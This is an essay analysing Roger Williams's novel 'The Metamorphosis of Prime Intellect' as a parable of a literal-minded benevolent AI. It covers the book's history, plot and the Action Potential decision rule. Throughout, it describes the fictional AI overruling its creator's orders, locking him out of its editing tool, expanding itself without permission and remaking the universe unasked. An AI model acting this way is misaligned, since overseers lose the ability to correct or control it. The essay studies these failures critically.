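# The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect as a Parable of Overliteral Benevolent AI

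## The novel: how it was written and what happens in it

Roger Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, wrote the science-fiction novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and 1995 and later put it online for free. The title character, Prime Intellect, is a superintelligent computer programmed to protect and obey human beings. It gains control of matter and energy, abolishes death and grants almost every wish, and some of the people in its care come to hate the result. The book contains extreme sex and violence, and Williams warns readers of this on its home page.

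People who write about AI cite the story mainly as a warning about value specification, the problem of stating an AI's goal so that pursuing it gives people what they want. An instruction as short as "prevent harm" leaves out most of what its author takes for granted, and a machine powerful enough to carry it out in full may do things the author would never have agreed to. Williams draws a similar connection in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay that accompanies the novel online. He observes that the fictional programmer does not know about later research on goal systems, which might have kept the machine from locking him out.

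### How the book came about

Williams began the novel in 1982, as a college student, with a plot outline and no idea how to end it. In *Technical Background*, he recalls deciding that year to assume that the universe is itself a big computer, so that the machine's powers would be possible. He then left the project alone for more than a decade and lost the outline. In 1994 an unusually vivid dream prompted him to start writing again. He finished the first chapter, wrote the others in bursts and reached the ending about a year later. He estimates that the writing itself took about fourteen days.

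For some years almost nobody read the novel. Williams remembers showing it to a few friends and not seriously trying to sell it, but Henrik Ingo writes in *Open Life* (2006) that Williams approached publishers many times. Readers found the novel through Kuro5hin, a discussion website where Williams posted essays and stories under the name localroger from 2001 to 2007.

Sources disagree about when the novel went online. TV Tropes gives 2002, and the copyright line on Williams's site reads 1994 and 2002, but the sales blurb on FictionDB dates the free release to January 2003. The January date is better supported because it is more specific and fits later events. The technology news site Slashdot ran a front-page review in February 2003, and Williams was publishing readership figures by April. The copyright line probably records when he prepared the web edition, which could easily have been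 a few weeks earlier.

By those April figures, between 5,000 and 10,000 people had read the novel. An online tip jar had brought in $750, which Williams thought a poor way for an author to pay the rent. The blurb later claimed more than 10,000 downloads. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams mentions receiving hundreds of e-mails from readers in the first few months. The response prompted him to outline a sequel, which was about half written in 2017.

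Williams published the paperback through Lulu, a print-on-demand company that, unlike its early competitors, charged authors no large setup fee. Tattered Cover dates the paperback to October 2003, while FictionDB lists the same ISBN under October 2006. The earlier date is more likely, because Williams already had a web page about the print edition in April 2006. Kuro5hin closed in 2016, and the full text is now on Williams's site.

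### The Three Laws

The programmer in the story, Lawrence, builds all his computers around the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov devised for his robot stories of the 1940s. One of Lawrence's machines explains them to a reporter:

1. A robot must not harm a person, or "through inaction allow a human being to come to harm".
2. A robot must obey people, unless they tell it to harm someone.
3. A robot must keep itself in working order and protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the other two Laws.

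Because the laws are ranked, a robot must disobey a command if obeying would hurt somebody, and it must accept its own destruction if that would save a life. Most of the plot follows from the clause about inaction, which requires Lawrence's machine to step in wherever it finds harm it can prevent, rather than merely avoid causing harm.

### From the laboratory to the Night of Miracles

The eight chapters move back and forth between the making of Prime Intellect and a period about six centuries later. Chronologically, the story starts with Lawrence at a university, where he develops a numbered series of computers called Intellects that learn from experience. Intellect 39 has a camera for a face and roughly the experience of a ten-year-old child, and it can argue competently with a clergyman about whether machines think. Lawrence keeps the source code to himself. He wants to give the world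 a finished program too tangled for anyone to remove the Laws, because he knows the military is interested and does not want his machines guiding missiles.

The chip manufacturer ChipTec then makes Lawrence an offer. Its engineers have discovered the Correlation Effect, a fictional phenomenon that sends signals instantly between two points without crossing the space between them, and have tested it over six miles. ChipTec had hoped to use it to reach the stars but has settled for building a computer. The processors in Lawrence's machines spend most of their time waiting to communicate with one another, and chips that use the effect would end this delay. With ChipTec's money, Lawrence spends eleven months assembling ten million of the chips into Prime Intellect, at a cost of $126 million.

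Prime Intellect becomes a television celebrity. At one broadcast a man with a rifle opens fire, and afterwards the machine refuses to appear with Lawrence in public, even on a direct order, because another sniper might be waiting. Lawrence is annoyed and proud because the First Law has overruled the Second for the first time. He later concludes that the military staged the shooting to see what the machine would do. Two military representatives, Blake and Mitchell, do not want a computer that will not kill. ChipTec gives Lawrence about two months to produce something profitable before it dismantles the project.

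Prime Intellect looks for a way to save itself and Lawrence's job. It asks for ChipTec's test data on the Correlation Effect and within a minute works out a new theory of physics in which the effect has unlimited range and can move matter as well as signals. It makes Lawrence's briefcase float above a table, then teleports Mitchell back to his colleagues and goes exploring. Lawrence is so shocked that minutes pass before he opens the Debugger, the tool he uses to inspect and edit the machine's concepts, and tries to add three restrictions. Prime Intellect accepts the first two and rejects the third. Lawrence could still go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, but he cannot bring himself to kill what he has spent his life creating.

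Meanwhile, Prime Intellect has found a hospital and, in it, Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old woman from Arkansas whose body is full of tumours. Her nurse, AnneMarie Davis, has been stealing her painkillers for years and trading them for cocaine, so Caroline's chart shows a tolerance for morphine that she does not have. Another nurse trusts the chart and gives her a dose that stops her heart. Prime Intellect knows almost nothing about medicine, so it compares Caroline's body with AnneMarie's. It squeezes Caroline's heart until it can restore the electrical rhythm, spends three minutes removing the morphine molecule by molecule, and also removes the cancer.

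Prime Intellect does not understand why Caroline remains frail, and it needs more computing power to find out. It takes a reject silicon crystal from a storeroom and in about twenty minutes turns it into a machine nearly ten times as powerful as itself. With the extra capacity, it reads the hospital's medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is frail simply because she is old, and that everyone else will grow frail with age too unless something prevents it.

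This begins the Night of Miracles. Blake and Mitchell find Lawrence on a park bench and demand that he switch the machine off. When Mitchell pulls the trigger of a pistol, the gun vanishes from his hand. Blake calls in a nuclear strike but learns that Prime Intellect has already replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with something harmless.

### The Change and Caroline's six centuries

Prime Intellect keeps copying itself until it is a network of billions of machines, and it shuts Lawrence out of further editing. Later, on its own initiative and against his wishes, it carries out the Change. It replaces the old universe of particles with a computation that tracks only the properties that matter to people. This takes far less capacity, which leaves Prime Intellect enough to attend to every person all the time. Williams's essay on the Singularity places the event in 1988.

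People call the new world Cyberspace. By the opening chapter, 590 years later, some fourteen trillion people live there. Nobody can die. Anyone can ask for and receive a private planet, a new face or an animal's body, and the main restriction is that a wish may not affect other people unless they agree. Murderers from the old world live alongside everyone else, because Prime Intellect sees no point in punishing people who can no longer hurt anybody.

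Caroline, whom the machine made young again without asking, despises all this. Her home is a white floor with gravity. She goes naked, practises skills nobody needs, and wears tattoos that a friend cut into her skin by hand, because she feels that nothing Prime Intellect gave her would be her own. Her one occupation is a sport in which players called Death Jockeys stage their own deaths and compete for originality. They play under a Death Contract, which delays Prime Intellect's rescue until the moment of death, and Caroline is the undisputed champion. She once infected herself with rabies so thoroughly that the machine needed fifty-six hours to restore her. She has also used a Death Contract for revenge, tricking AnneMarie, the former nurse, into torments that destroyed her mind.

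At a party for people who killed before the Change, a guest named Crandall asks Caroline what happened to the rest of the universe, and she asks Prime Intellect. It answers that 14,623 planets besides Earth had life of some kind, by a very loose definition, and that creatures on 429 of them were complex enough that they might one day have learned to use technology. It recorded them all, overwrote the originals and left the records inactive. Caroline decides to confront the man responsible.

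### The journey, the collapse and the empty Earth

Lawrence has withdrawn to the north pole of a small private planet and discourages visitors with an ordeal that begins at the south pole. Four or five people attempt it each day, but only eight have reached him in nearly two hundred years. Caroline arrives on a bare mesa under a sun so large and close that a few minutes' exposure would kill her. Her only refuge is a wrecked spaceship a kilometre out to sea, and she swims to it through a scorching noon, staying underwater except to breathe. The ship contains a huge computer modelled on the original Prime Intellect. Visitors are supposed to repair it and fly to Lawrence.

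Caroline refuses, because waking the machine would feel like approving of it. Instead she welds empty cylinders into an outrigger canoe, which nobody has tried before. She leaves the wreck 86 days after entering it, then rows and sails six thousand kilometres, which takes another 186 days.

She has come to accuse Lawrence of murdering hundreds of worlds. He meets her on the beach, tired, sorry and unable to put anything right. He tells her that he never imagined the computer could become so strong, and that he would have smashed it if he had. "Sometimes the truth is stupid," he says. The Debugger still lets him look into Prime Intellect's mind, and he has spent nearly six hundred years watching it for signs of instability. He has tried to persuade it to revive the alien worlds and failed.

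Caroline's anger gives way to curiosity, and she gets Lawrence to teach her how the machine works, which leads to its downfall. He shows her a number on an old television set, the Action Potential for reversing the Change. If it drops below one, Prime Intellect must act. Caroline argues to the machine that life in Cyberspace is turning people into something no longer human, and the number falls as she speaks. Lawrence warns her that Prime Intellect lacks the resources to undo what it did, and that the most likely outcome is a universe frozen for ever. He weeps, then decides that she is right, says so aloud, and asks the machine to begin stimulating the pleasure centre of his brain. The number slips to 0.999, the island disappears, and the world disintegrates around them.

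Lawrence and Caroline wake young and naked on an Earth with no other people and nothing made by humans. Whether this Earth is real is disputed. They walk to the Ozarks, the hill country that runs through Caroline's home state, and have several children, hoping to restart the human race. Lawrence dies forty-two years after the fall of Prime Intellect. Caroline outlives him by thirty-one years, and before she dies she tells her eldest daughter about the machine and Cyberspace and makes her swear to keep it secret.

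## How the duty to prevent harm leads to a remade world

Prime Intellect remakes the universe by following a decision rule that Lawrence gave it. In the jacket copy on the novel's home page, Williams traces the trouble to Lawrence's failure to foresee how much harm the machine would be able to perceive and what it might have to do to prevent that harm. Prime Intellect's duty to prevent harm was small while it knew the world only through television cameras and conversation, but it grew once the machine could scan a hospital, and then a planet.

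### The Action Potential

Lawrence explains the rule to Caroline in chapter seven. For any action it considers, Prime Intellect works out a fraction under each of the Three Laws, which Williams calls the Action Potential:

Action Potential = impact of acting ÷ impact of not acting

Under the First Law, "impact" means harm to human beings. If the fraction is below one, not acting would do more harm than acting, so Prime Intellect must act. Most fractions are very large or very small. When a player dies under a Death Contract, for example, the First Law fraction is zero until Prime Intellect revives her, because reviving her does no harm and leaving her dead would do the greatest possible harm.

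Lawrence also grades harms by severity. Directly causing a death is severity one, and no other violation of the First Law can count for as much. The novel gives no scale, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a death counts as 100 and that altering someone's body without permission counts as 10. A patient who has not agreed to treatment will die without it:

10 ÷ 100 = 0.1

Prime Intellect must treat her even if she has refused. If the penalty for ignoring her wishes rises from 10 to 99, against 100 for a death, the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and the machine must still act. As long as a breach of consent ranks below a death, one breach can never outweigh one death prevented. The same holds for larger numbers of people. If a billion patients would each die without treatment that they do not want, both halves of the fraction grow a billionfold and the original ratio of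 0.1 does not change.

The fraction also does not show how large the stakes are. Lawrence tricks the machine into displaying the Action Potential for showing him the code it has run since the Change. The figure is 1.065, and he explains that the impacts on both sides are enormous. A choice between two nearly equal disasters can therefore produce the same number as a choice between two trivial outcomes, and a slight change of opinion could reverse either choice.

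In his technical notes, Williams doubts that the makers of a real thinking machine would understand it well enough to add anything like these registers. In the story, the registers let the reader see why the machine does what it does.

An earlier computer, Intellect 39, shows how Lawrence's machines weigh one life against another. A reporter asks it to imagine Lawrence drowning half a mile from shore and a convicted murderer a quarter of a mile out. It would save the murderer because that rescue is more likely to succeed, although it would also consider the danger to others if the murderer seemed likely to kill again. Lawrence never taught it this, and he is delighted. The First Law protects everyone equally, so a machine that follows it gives its maker no priority.

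### The sniper test

After the studio shooting, Prime Intellect refuses to appear in public with Lawrence because of how the Laws are ranked. Orders bind it only under the Second Law, so they cannot outweigh a risk to someone's life.

Lawrence is willing to go back on stage despite his fear, but Prime Intellect overrules him. The possibility of a second gunman is enough, even without evidence of one. Lawrence believes he could change its mind only by convincing it that he was safe.

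Lawrence could instead use the Debugger to delete the link between live television and snipers, which he expects would be easy to find, but he is too proud of the machine's first independent act to undo it. When Blake, one of the two military men, complains that such stubbornness in the software could limit its uses, Lawrence answers "Good". He takes the episode as proof that the Laws work, but it also shows that Prime Intellect will overrule a person in order to protect them.

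### From one patient to everybody

Prime Intellect goes to the hospital out of curiosity, the one human emotion that Lawrence worked hard to give it. It has never met anyone sicker than a visitor with a cold. It has learned to find people by signs such as body temperature and electrical fields, and Caroline, who weighs forty kilograms and is close to death, matches so few of them that it needs several moments to recognise her as human.

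The First Law then requires Prime Intellect to restart Caroline's heart. Because it uses AnneMarie, the nurse, as its standard of health, it treats most of the differences it finds in Caroline as damage to repair. This works well enough for the tumours. But its grasp of harm is still crude. When it clears the morphine from Caroline's brain, it doesn't notice that her pain has come back.

Prime Intellect then runs short of capacity. Caroline is too frail to leave unwatched, and it cannot watch her and study human physiology at the same time. One of its 4,612 programs only looks for new connections between ideas, most of which Prime Intellect throws away. This time the program finds a useful one. Prime Intellect could use its control of matter to improve its own hardware, which would let it obey the Three Laws better.

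Prime Intellect grows without being told to by Lawrence, because a larger machine can prevent more harm and nothing in its programming forbids it. The silicon crystals it needs are in "its" building, so it does not occur to Prime Intellect that they belong to somebody else. The design does not require new permission either. Williams notes that the first crystal only extends the existing hardware, and that Lawrence would probably have done the same if ChipTec had given him another hundred million processors.

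Once the enlarged machine learns about ageing, it has several billion patients who will die without its help, instead of one. The First Law forbids it to let any of them die through inaction, so it must intervene in every human body, and its duty does not end when a patient recovers.

Prime Intellect deals with nuclear weapons in the same way. It consults nobody beforehand, and tells Lawrence that it could see no positive reason to leave them in existence. Blake protests that removing every radioactive atom on Earth will ruin research and medicine and kill the crews of nuclear submarines. Prime Intellect replies that it can do the research and medicine better itself. It is also maintaining the heat output of reactors that generate electricity, and it has adjusted the buoyancy of ships because the replacement atoms are less dense.

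### Three edits and a closed Debugger

As all this begins, Lawrence loses several minutes to shock, then tries to set limits. The Debugger works on the Global Association Table, a vast web of linked concepts that the machine writes as it learns. Any rule Lawrence adds takes its meaning from those links, which he knows do not always match what he has in mind.

He enters three new violations of the First Law, each at severity two:

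1. Changing a person's position, composition or any other characteristic without permission. Prime Intellect accepts this.
2. Interpreting the contents of a person's mind in order to understand or predict their behaviour. Prime Intellect accepts this too.
3. Using any technology to manipulate a person's surroundings without permission. Prime Intellect rejects this, citing an existing conflict with the First Law.

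Lawrence checks the registers and finds the machine acting under a huge First Law compulsion. He remembers that a hospital is less than two kilometres away and works out what is happening.

Williams does not explain why Prime Intellect accepts Lawrence's first rule but not his third, although rearranging Caroline's body without asking clearly breaks the first. The word "existing" suggests timing is part of the answer. Lawrence stops to think before he enters the third rule, and by then Prime Intellect may already have found Caroline. The third rule is also much broader. It would cover the gun Prime Intellect takes from Mitchell, the warheads, and eventually the whole physical world.

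Lawrence probably overestimates what the third edit could have done. Interfering, at severity two, would still have ranked below a death, so Prime Intellect could have gone on removing whatever might kill people. The rule would have mattered mainly for smaller harms, where the penalty for interfering could have outweighed the reason to act.

While it is still working on Caroline, Prime Intellect restricts the Debugger so that Lawrence can look but no longer change anything. Lawrence says it fears what might happen if it let him edit. The fear makes sense under the formula because he has just tried to make rescues harder and might try again. Letting him edit puts lives at risk, while blocking him only frustrates his wishes. In a later essay, Williams calls this Lawrence's real failure.

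The second edit stays in force for six centuries. It protects people's privacy, but it also keeps Prime Intellect from looking inside a person's mind to see whether they are miserable, so the machine has to judge by what people say and do. The edit also leaves a loophole, because a person can still name a neuron and ask the machine to stimulate it.

### Why nobody cuts the power

Just after the third edit fails, Lawrence thinks he still has a good chance of killing Prime Intellect with the circuit breakers, but that chance soon disappears. The first crystal, once running, draws nearly a megawatt, which Prime Intellect supplies through the Correlation Effect. By the time Mitchell demands that Lawrence switch Prime Intellect off, Lawrence no longer expects the breakers to work.

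An order to shut down would probably have failed as well. Intellect 39 tells the reporter that it would have to switch itself off if someone with the authority told it to. But such an order falls under the Second Law, and once a patient depends on the machine, switching off would let her die through inaction, which the overriding First Law forbids.

Williams gives Lawrence several motives for leaving the breakers alone. He loves the machine, and he compares making it to having a child, since parents don't know whether they will raise a doctor or a tyrant either. He admits to himself that he built it to prove that he could and to enjoy the glory. He also thinks the odds favour him because the Three Laws passed their test so well, though that test was a single incident that he himself considers staged. He leaves the machine running even though he knows there is no limit to how badly things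 could go.

Blake and Mitchell lose time too, spending the same minutes arguing with ChipTec's managers about whether to shut down Prime Intellect. The company's president warns that they would probably lose the new technology along with the machine. They storm out to deal with Prime Intellect, but see Lawrence on his bench and stop to argue with him instead.

### What the Change changes

After the Night of Miracles, Prime Intellect can rescue anyone, but it still has to guard people in a universe it did not design, where bodies break and it must watch for accidents. Chapter seven explains the Change by the same rule as the first rescue. The Action Potential fell below one, so the machine had to act.

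Because the novel's universe is a computer, Prime Intellect can reprogram it. In chapter four, the machine finds that the universe can hold about 10^81 bits, and that the old laws of physics waste this capacity because they require a record of every particle.

One kilogram of rock contains roughly 10^25 atoms, but a few million numbers could describe its shape, weight, colour, warmth and hardness closely enough for human sight and touch. The Change saves storage by replacing atom-by-atom records with this kind of description throughout the universe, including for human bodies. It leaves people's thought processes as they were, which fits Lawrence's rule against interpreting minds. Divided among the fourteen trillion people of Caroline's time, 10^81 bits would come to about 7 × 10^67 each.

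After the Change, Prime Intellect can easily prevent harm. It no longer has to spot a falling rock and catch it, because the rock moves only as Prime Intellect computes. The Change succeeds by the rule Lawrence wrote, and he tells Caroline that hardly anything has affected the First Law since it happened.

The new world may also contain less than the old one. When Caroline wakes to a meadowlark's song after the collapse, she reflects on how many people forget to put animals in the worlds they design.

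Nobody can check Prime Intellect's work, because it converted its own program to run on the new foundation and refuses to tell Lawrence how. Lawrence compares the result to a Russian novel translated into English and then into Japanese, with the novel itself doing the second translation. Williams's 1982 outline put a couple of thousand years between the first faster-than-light signals and the rewriting of the universe, but in the finished book people have no such time to notice a mistake.

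### The alien worlds

According to Lawrence, Prime Intellect overwrites the 429 planets with complex life because their creatures might learn to do to humans what humans have done to them through Prime Intellect. He calls this "a very small risk of a very great harm".

Invented numbers show how a small risk can settle the matter. Suppose there is one chance in a million that aliens will someday kill all five billion people on Earth. On average, leaving the aliens alone then costs 5,000 human lives. Shutting them down costs nothing under the First Law, because Lawrence defined "human" in a way that leaves out animals and aliens:

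0 ÷ 5,000 = 0

Because the numerator is zero, any risk at all, even one in a trillion, would force Prime Intellect to act. If the aliens did count as human, with a billion on each planet, shutting down 429 billion of them would give a fraction of 85.8 million, and Prime Intellect could not do it. Even if being switched off were only a thousandth as bad as dying, the fraction would be 85,800, and the shutdown would still be forbidden. The decision therefore depends on whether the definition of "human" includes the aliens, and the size of the risk hardly matters.

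Lawrence insists that the alien worlds are inactive rather than gone, since the machine kept complete records of them. Caroline asks how likely they are to become active again. "Not much," he says, and she replies that they are dead, then. The formula supports her view, because restarting the aliens would put people at some risk, while leaving them switched off harms nobody the First Law covers. The machine therefore has no reason to bring them back, though the records mean it could still reconsider. Over the centuries, Prime Intellect becomes less sure who counts as human, and that doubt later contributes to its downfall.

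### Four faults

Lawrence's design has four separate faults, and repairing one would not have repaired the rest.

The clause about inaction has the most effect on the plot. Without it, Prime Intellect would have had no First Law duty to restart Caroline's heart or to abolish ageing. It would still have gained control of matter, because it began using the Correlation Effect to save itself and Lawrence's job, and people could still have ordered miracles under the Second Law. But removing the clause would also allow a machine to let a patient die when it could save her with almost no effort.

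Giving consent more weight would not have been enough. If Lawrence had ranked it level with death, the fraction for treating Caroline would have been 100 ÷ 100, or exactly one, and the machine would not have had to help. She could not give permission, so she would probably have died. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree, and they stop when a patient who understands the choice says no. Lawrence's edit does not distinguish between someone who has refused and someone who cannot answer.

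A wider definition of "human" would have spared the aliens without changing how Prime Intellect treated people on Earth. The narrow definition may have been the easiest fault to correct, but Lawrence had only minutes to think of a fix and was not thinking about aliens.

Once no one could correct Prime Intellect, its other three faults became permanent. This followed from Lawrence's precautions against the military. He had tied the Laws so closely to everything else the machine knew that it probably could not have spoken or reasoned without them. When Prime Intellect closed the Debugger, it completed that protection and locked Lawrence out too. Leaving the Debugger open would also have been dangerous, because anyone who took control of the console could have rewritten the machine's idea of harm, and Blake and Mitchell were a short walk away.

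## How granted wishes go wrong and the new world ends

After the Change, Prime Intellect seldom has to act under the First Law, so it spends most of its effort granting wishes under the Second Law, which requires obedience. It never asks people why they want something. A man named Fred has it suspend normal healing in his house so that he can live there as a walking corpse. In his essay on the Singularity, Williams observes that the machine's goals amount to people's immediate desires. It has no separate idea of a good life to weigh against a request.

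When two people's wishes conflict, Prime Intellect usually defers to whoever owns the thing in dispute. Whoever designs a private world sets its rules, and guests accept them or stay away. After one game, Caroline's opponent asks to keep part of her body as a trophy. Prime Intellect leaves the decision to Caroline, who wants the part back. A wish that could ruin only the person making it is harder to handle, because nobody else has a claim that could stop it.

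### The Death Contract

Caroline seeks out pain because it is one of the few things in Cyberspace that still feels real to her. Prime Intellect gets in the way even when it tries to help. It is always listening, so it treats a cry for help as an order and ends the ordeal at once.

The Death Contract solves this by making Prime Intellect ignore later orders. Caroline sets a time limit, such as twelve hours, and feels a buzz as Prime Intellect cuts off contact. It then follows her last command even if she changes her mind, much as Odysseus's sailors left him tied to the mast when he begged to be freed. The contract ends when the time runs out, when the owner of the world she is in stops it, or when she is about to die.

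Letting her die would obey the Second Law but break the First, so Prime Intellect obeys her until the last moment and then restores her. Williams does not explain why Prime Intellect gives hours of agony so little weight under the First Law. The reason is probably that she has agreed to them and the machine can repair any injury.

The rabies experiment supports this explanation. The disease destroyed the structures that held Caroline's mind together, and Prime Intellect had to rebuild her from temporary copies it had already marked for erasure. It called its conduct negligent and told her it would cut short any future experience that threatened the same damage. It had let her suffer for days and objected only to the risk of losing her permanently.

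Caroline's orders before the game also conflict with her wishes during it, and both fall under the Second Law. Lawrence tracks this conflict using the Action Potential, the harm of acting divided by the harm of not acting. Here, acting means rescuing her when she changes her mind. This ratio was 1.12 at first, meaning that breaking the contract was 12 percent more harmful than letting it run, so Prime Intellect left her alone.

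Then Caroline took her revenge on AnneMarie under a contract with no time limit, and AnneMarie never recovered. The figure fell to 0.99. At that level, Prime Intellect would have had to step in whenever a player had second thoughts, which would have made the contract worthless. Adding time limits raised the figure to 1.06, because Prime Intellect became confident that a game would not destroy anyone else so quickly and directly.

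The contract Caroline accepts when she sets out to reach Lawrence has no time limit, because Prime Intellect makes an exception for him as its maker.

### Wireheading

AnneMarie became what Williams calls a wirehead, someone who stimulates the brain's pleasure centres directly. Wireheads in the novel find the right neurons by trial and error, have Prime Intellect turn the pleasure up as far as it will go, and never do anything again.

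Lawrence banned Prime Intellect from interpreting minds to keep it out of people's heads, but a person who tells it to "stimulate this neuron" has already done the interpreting. In the novel, Lawrence explains that such an order doesn't break the rule because it describes a physical act from the outside.

Prime Intellect interprets the rule just as narrowly elsewhere. Fred has spent years learning to control other people's hormones and brain chemistry during games. Prime Intellect does not count these as part of their "thought process", so it can flood a mind with terror or pleasure but may not look at the result.

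Another of Lawrence's rules makes wireheading hard to escape. Prime Intellect may not alter people without their permission, and someone who feels perfect pleasure has no reason to give it, so their last wish stays in force.

### Who counts as human

Prime Intellect serves only human beings, so it matters whether a wirehead is still a person. It started with a physical test, under which a human was someone born in a human body, with the right DNA, a sufficiently complex brain and the use of language. Once people could leave those bodies, many turned themselves into animals, and some gave up bodies altogether. Prime Intellect still treated them as human because it thinks of a person as a mind.

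According to Lawrence, Prime Intellect now sees a human being as something that began in a human body and keeps having desires for it to satisfy. Caroline points out that this is circular. The Laws tell Prime Intellect to serve human beings, and it recognises human beings as the ones it serves under the Laws. Lawrence agrees that this "is exactly the problem".

The definition of a human is not fully circular, because it requires a human birth. Prime Intellect has excluded the aliens on that basis, but it has no rule for when someone stops being human. Wireheads had human births and made a wish that Prime Intellect is still granting, yet they want nothing further and have no contact with anyone. Prime Intellect leans towards counting them as human, but has doubts. If they are no longer human, it has in effect helped to kill people in its care.

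### From 37 to 0.999

These doubts contribute to the Action Potential for reversing the Change. The table gives Williams's figures from AnneMarie's ruin to the end.

| Action Potential | What brings it there |
|---|---|
| 37 | The figure just before AnneMarie's ruin |
| About 12 | Caroline drives AnneMarie insane |
| 4.6 | Over the centuries, people grow stranger and the stored aliens look more human by comparison |
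| 3.8 | Caroline says that she has not been human since the Change, because a human being needs something to struggle against |
| 3.2 | She says that reversing the Change might make some people human again, but that it is too late for those like AnneMarie |
| 2.8 | She says that nobody comes back from wireheading and that Prime Intellect will have to help more and more people into it |
| 1.4 | She says that, given enough time, everybody will do it |
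| 1.12 | She concludes that the Change will cause far more death than it prevented; the figure swings between 1.1 and 1.3 before settling |
| 1.002 | Lawrence says that he agrees with her |
| 0.999 | Lawrence asks Prime Intellect to find and stimulate the pleasure centre of his brain |

If the estimated harm of reversing the Change stayed the same, the fall from 37 to 12 means that Prime Intellect's estimate of the harm of leaving it in place roughly tripled. One more casualty in so large a population could not have caused that, so AnneMarie's case must have changed how Prime Intellect judged everyone in her condition, and perhaps everyone who might end up in it.

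The aliens also account for much of the decline. Prime Intellect could shut them down because they did not count as human. But as more people live as animals or as minds without bodies, it gets harder to say how the aliens differ from humans. The aliens lived on four hundred worlds and outnumbered humanity at the time of the Change, so even a small chance that they count as human adds a lot to the harm of leaving them switched off.

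Caroline then brings the figure from 4.6 down to 1.12 in about five minutes, although nothing in Cyberspace has changed. Her contract still prevents Prime Intellect from answering her, so she watches the number to see the effect of each remark. Prime Intellect gives some weight to her opening statement about herself because it cannot read her mind to check it. It also treats her as a sign of where other people are heading. Her claim that everyone will eventually wirehead has the largest effect, halving the figure.

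Lawrence's agreement lowers the figure to 1.002 without adding a new reason. His final request probably works because it is an example of what Caroline predicted. Lawrence, who made Prime Intellect and guarded its stability for centuries, asks to become a wirehead, and the Second Law requires the machine to help him.

### Why a value near one is dangerous

Lawrence fears figures close to one because acting on such a figure can change it. Suppose the figure is 0.999 and Prime Intellect starts to reverse the Change. The first steps put people at some risk, which raises the harm of acting and pushes the figure to 1.001. Prime Intellect must then stop, which removes the risk and returns the figure to 0.999, so it must start again. If the figure were 37, a shift that small would not affect the decision. Engineers avoid the same problem in a thermostat by switching it on at one temperature and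 off at a slightly higher one, but Lawrence's rule has only one threshold.

In the original machine, he explains, a loop like this would have crashed the program that settles Second Law questions. Prime Intellect would have assigned more processors to the job until all of them had crashed, leaving another program, the Ego Interpreter, waiting forever for an answer. The crash would also have ruined the machine's table of concepts, so Lawrence would have had to load a backup.

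The enlarged Prime Intellect is a network of billions of copies arranged in ranks. A copy that crashes can recover if one above it restarts it, which happens from time to time when the Death Jockeys cause trouble. If nothing restarts it, all the copies below it eventually fail too. The top copy, which descends directly from the original hardware, has nothing above it to restart it. It also reports to Lawrence and takes a particular interest in Caroline, so their conversation puts the strain on this copy.

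A low figure alone does not bring the system down. Caroline reminds Lawrence that the Death Contract has stayed at 1.06 for a very long time, so she needs him to push this one below the line. Once it falls below, Prime Intellect must reverse the Change, but according to Lawrence it no longer has the resources. His account of the Action Potential includes no check on whether an act is possible.

### Whether Caroline is right

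Caroline's argument depends on the fact that even a small yearly risk, if it stays the same, eventually overtakes almost everyone. Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a wirehead each year, and nobody ever comes back. After 590 years, about 94 percent of people would still be living ordinary lives, but after 100,000 years, only about one in 22,000 would be.

But the risk might fall over time, because the people most drawn to wireheading would probably do it early, leaving those who, like Caroline, find it repellent. If the risk were one percent in the first century and halved in every century after that, about 98 percent of people would never wirehead. Caroline offers Prime Intellect no evidence about the rate, only the comparison with a black hole.

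She is also too quick to treat wireheading as permanent. Prime Intellect rebuilt her mind after rabies, so it could presumably stop stimulating someone's neurons. It would need the person's permission, but people could give that in advance. The Death Contract already has a time limit, and a similar limit would suit wireheading. Prime Intellect could end each period of stimulation after a year, let the person recover and ask whether they wanted to go on.

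Her claim that Prime Intellect will have to help people wirehead conflicts with the ranking of the Laws. If wireheading is a kind of death, the First Law forbids the machine to grant the wish, whatever the Second Law requires. Prime Intellect once disobeyed Lawrence because there might have been a sniper. Serious doubts about whether wireheads are still alive should likewise have made it refuse their wishes, and Lawrence's last request as well. Williams does not explain why these doubts don't stop it.

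The Change may not be to blame for the wireheads, though Lawrence says there would be none without it. Prime Intellect was already sending electrons into the nerves of Caroline's heart on the day it found her, so it could probably have stimulated a brain before the Change too.

Caroline has a stronger case that wireheads are as good as dead. Williams agrees, writing in his essay that the story implicitly treats them as no longer "existing". If so, Prime Intellect has a good reason to stop granting wishes to become a wirehead, but that does not mean it should end the world for fourteen trillion people, nearly all of whom have had no say.

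Prime Intellect misses this because its rule compares one act with doing nothing. When asked about reversing the Change, it weighs a reversal against leaving everything as it is, so it doesn't consider banning wireheading instead. Lawrence's earlier computer, Intellect 39, was more flexible. When the reporter asked it to choose between two drowning men, it answered that in real life there might be a "meta-solution", an option the question had left out. Caroline's argument works on Prime Intellect mostly because it does not look for such a solution.

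### Two readings of the last chapter

Lawrence expects everything to freeze, but he and Caroline wake on an empty Earth. He quickly decides it is real because he notices a diffraction band in the shadow of a tree, a faint arc made by light bending around the edge of a leaf. Prime Intellect does not simulate this effect unless someone asks for it. He recognises the pits around them as the basements of ChipTec, and Caroline has woken in the ruins of a building whose broken sign reads "Experimental Therapy Wing". Lawrence has been short-sighted since he was five, but his new body has perfect vision. He concludes that Prime Intellect lost their old bodies in the collapse and grew new ones from their DNA.

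The years that follow fit this explanation. Williams describes valleys scarred by floods from vanished dams, and Lawrence and Caroline age and die. But a detailed enough simulation could include all of this. The diffraction band shows only that Prime Intellect did not make the light in its usual way.

In his essay, Williams raises the other possibility, that Lawrence and Caroline might wake in Cyberspace in an "unwritten Chapter 9". Their years on Earth would then have been Prime Intellect's attempt to learn how to keep people happy in the long run, after it found that it could not rely entirely on what they think they need. He adds that Caroline would be furious when she found out, and that Prime Intellect might have to make her forget.

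Williams's plans for the sequel also support the Cyberspace reading. They start from the assumption that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace, although he warns that "it won't be quite that simple". The case for this reading rests mainly on what he wrote after the novel. The novel by itself gives more support to a real Earth, because Lawrence knows how the simulations work and nothing in the last chapter proves him wrong.

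Some details of the story fit it well, though. Caroline was still under Lawrence's contract, which had no time limit, when the island vanished. Life on the empty Earth resembles a very long Death Contract, in which Prime Intellect does not answer and nobody comes to the rescue. The chapter ends at Caroline's death, when Prime Intellect would normally restore her.

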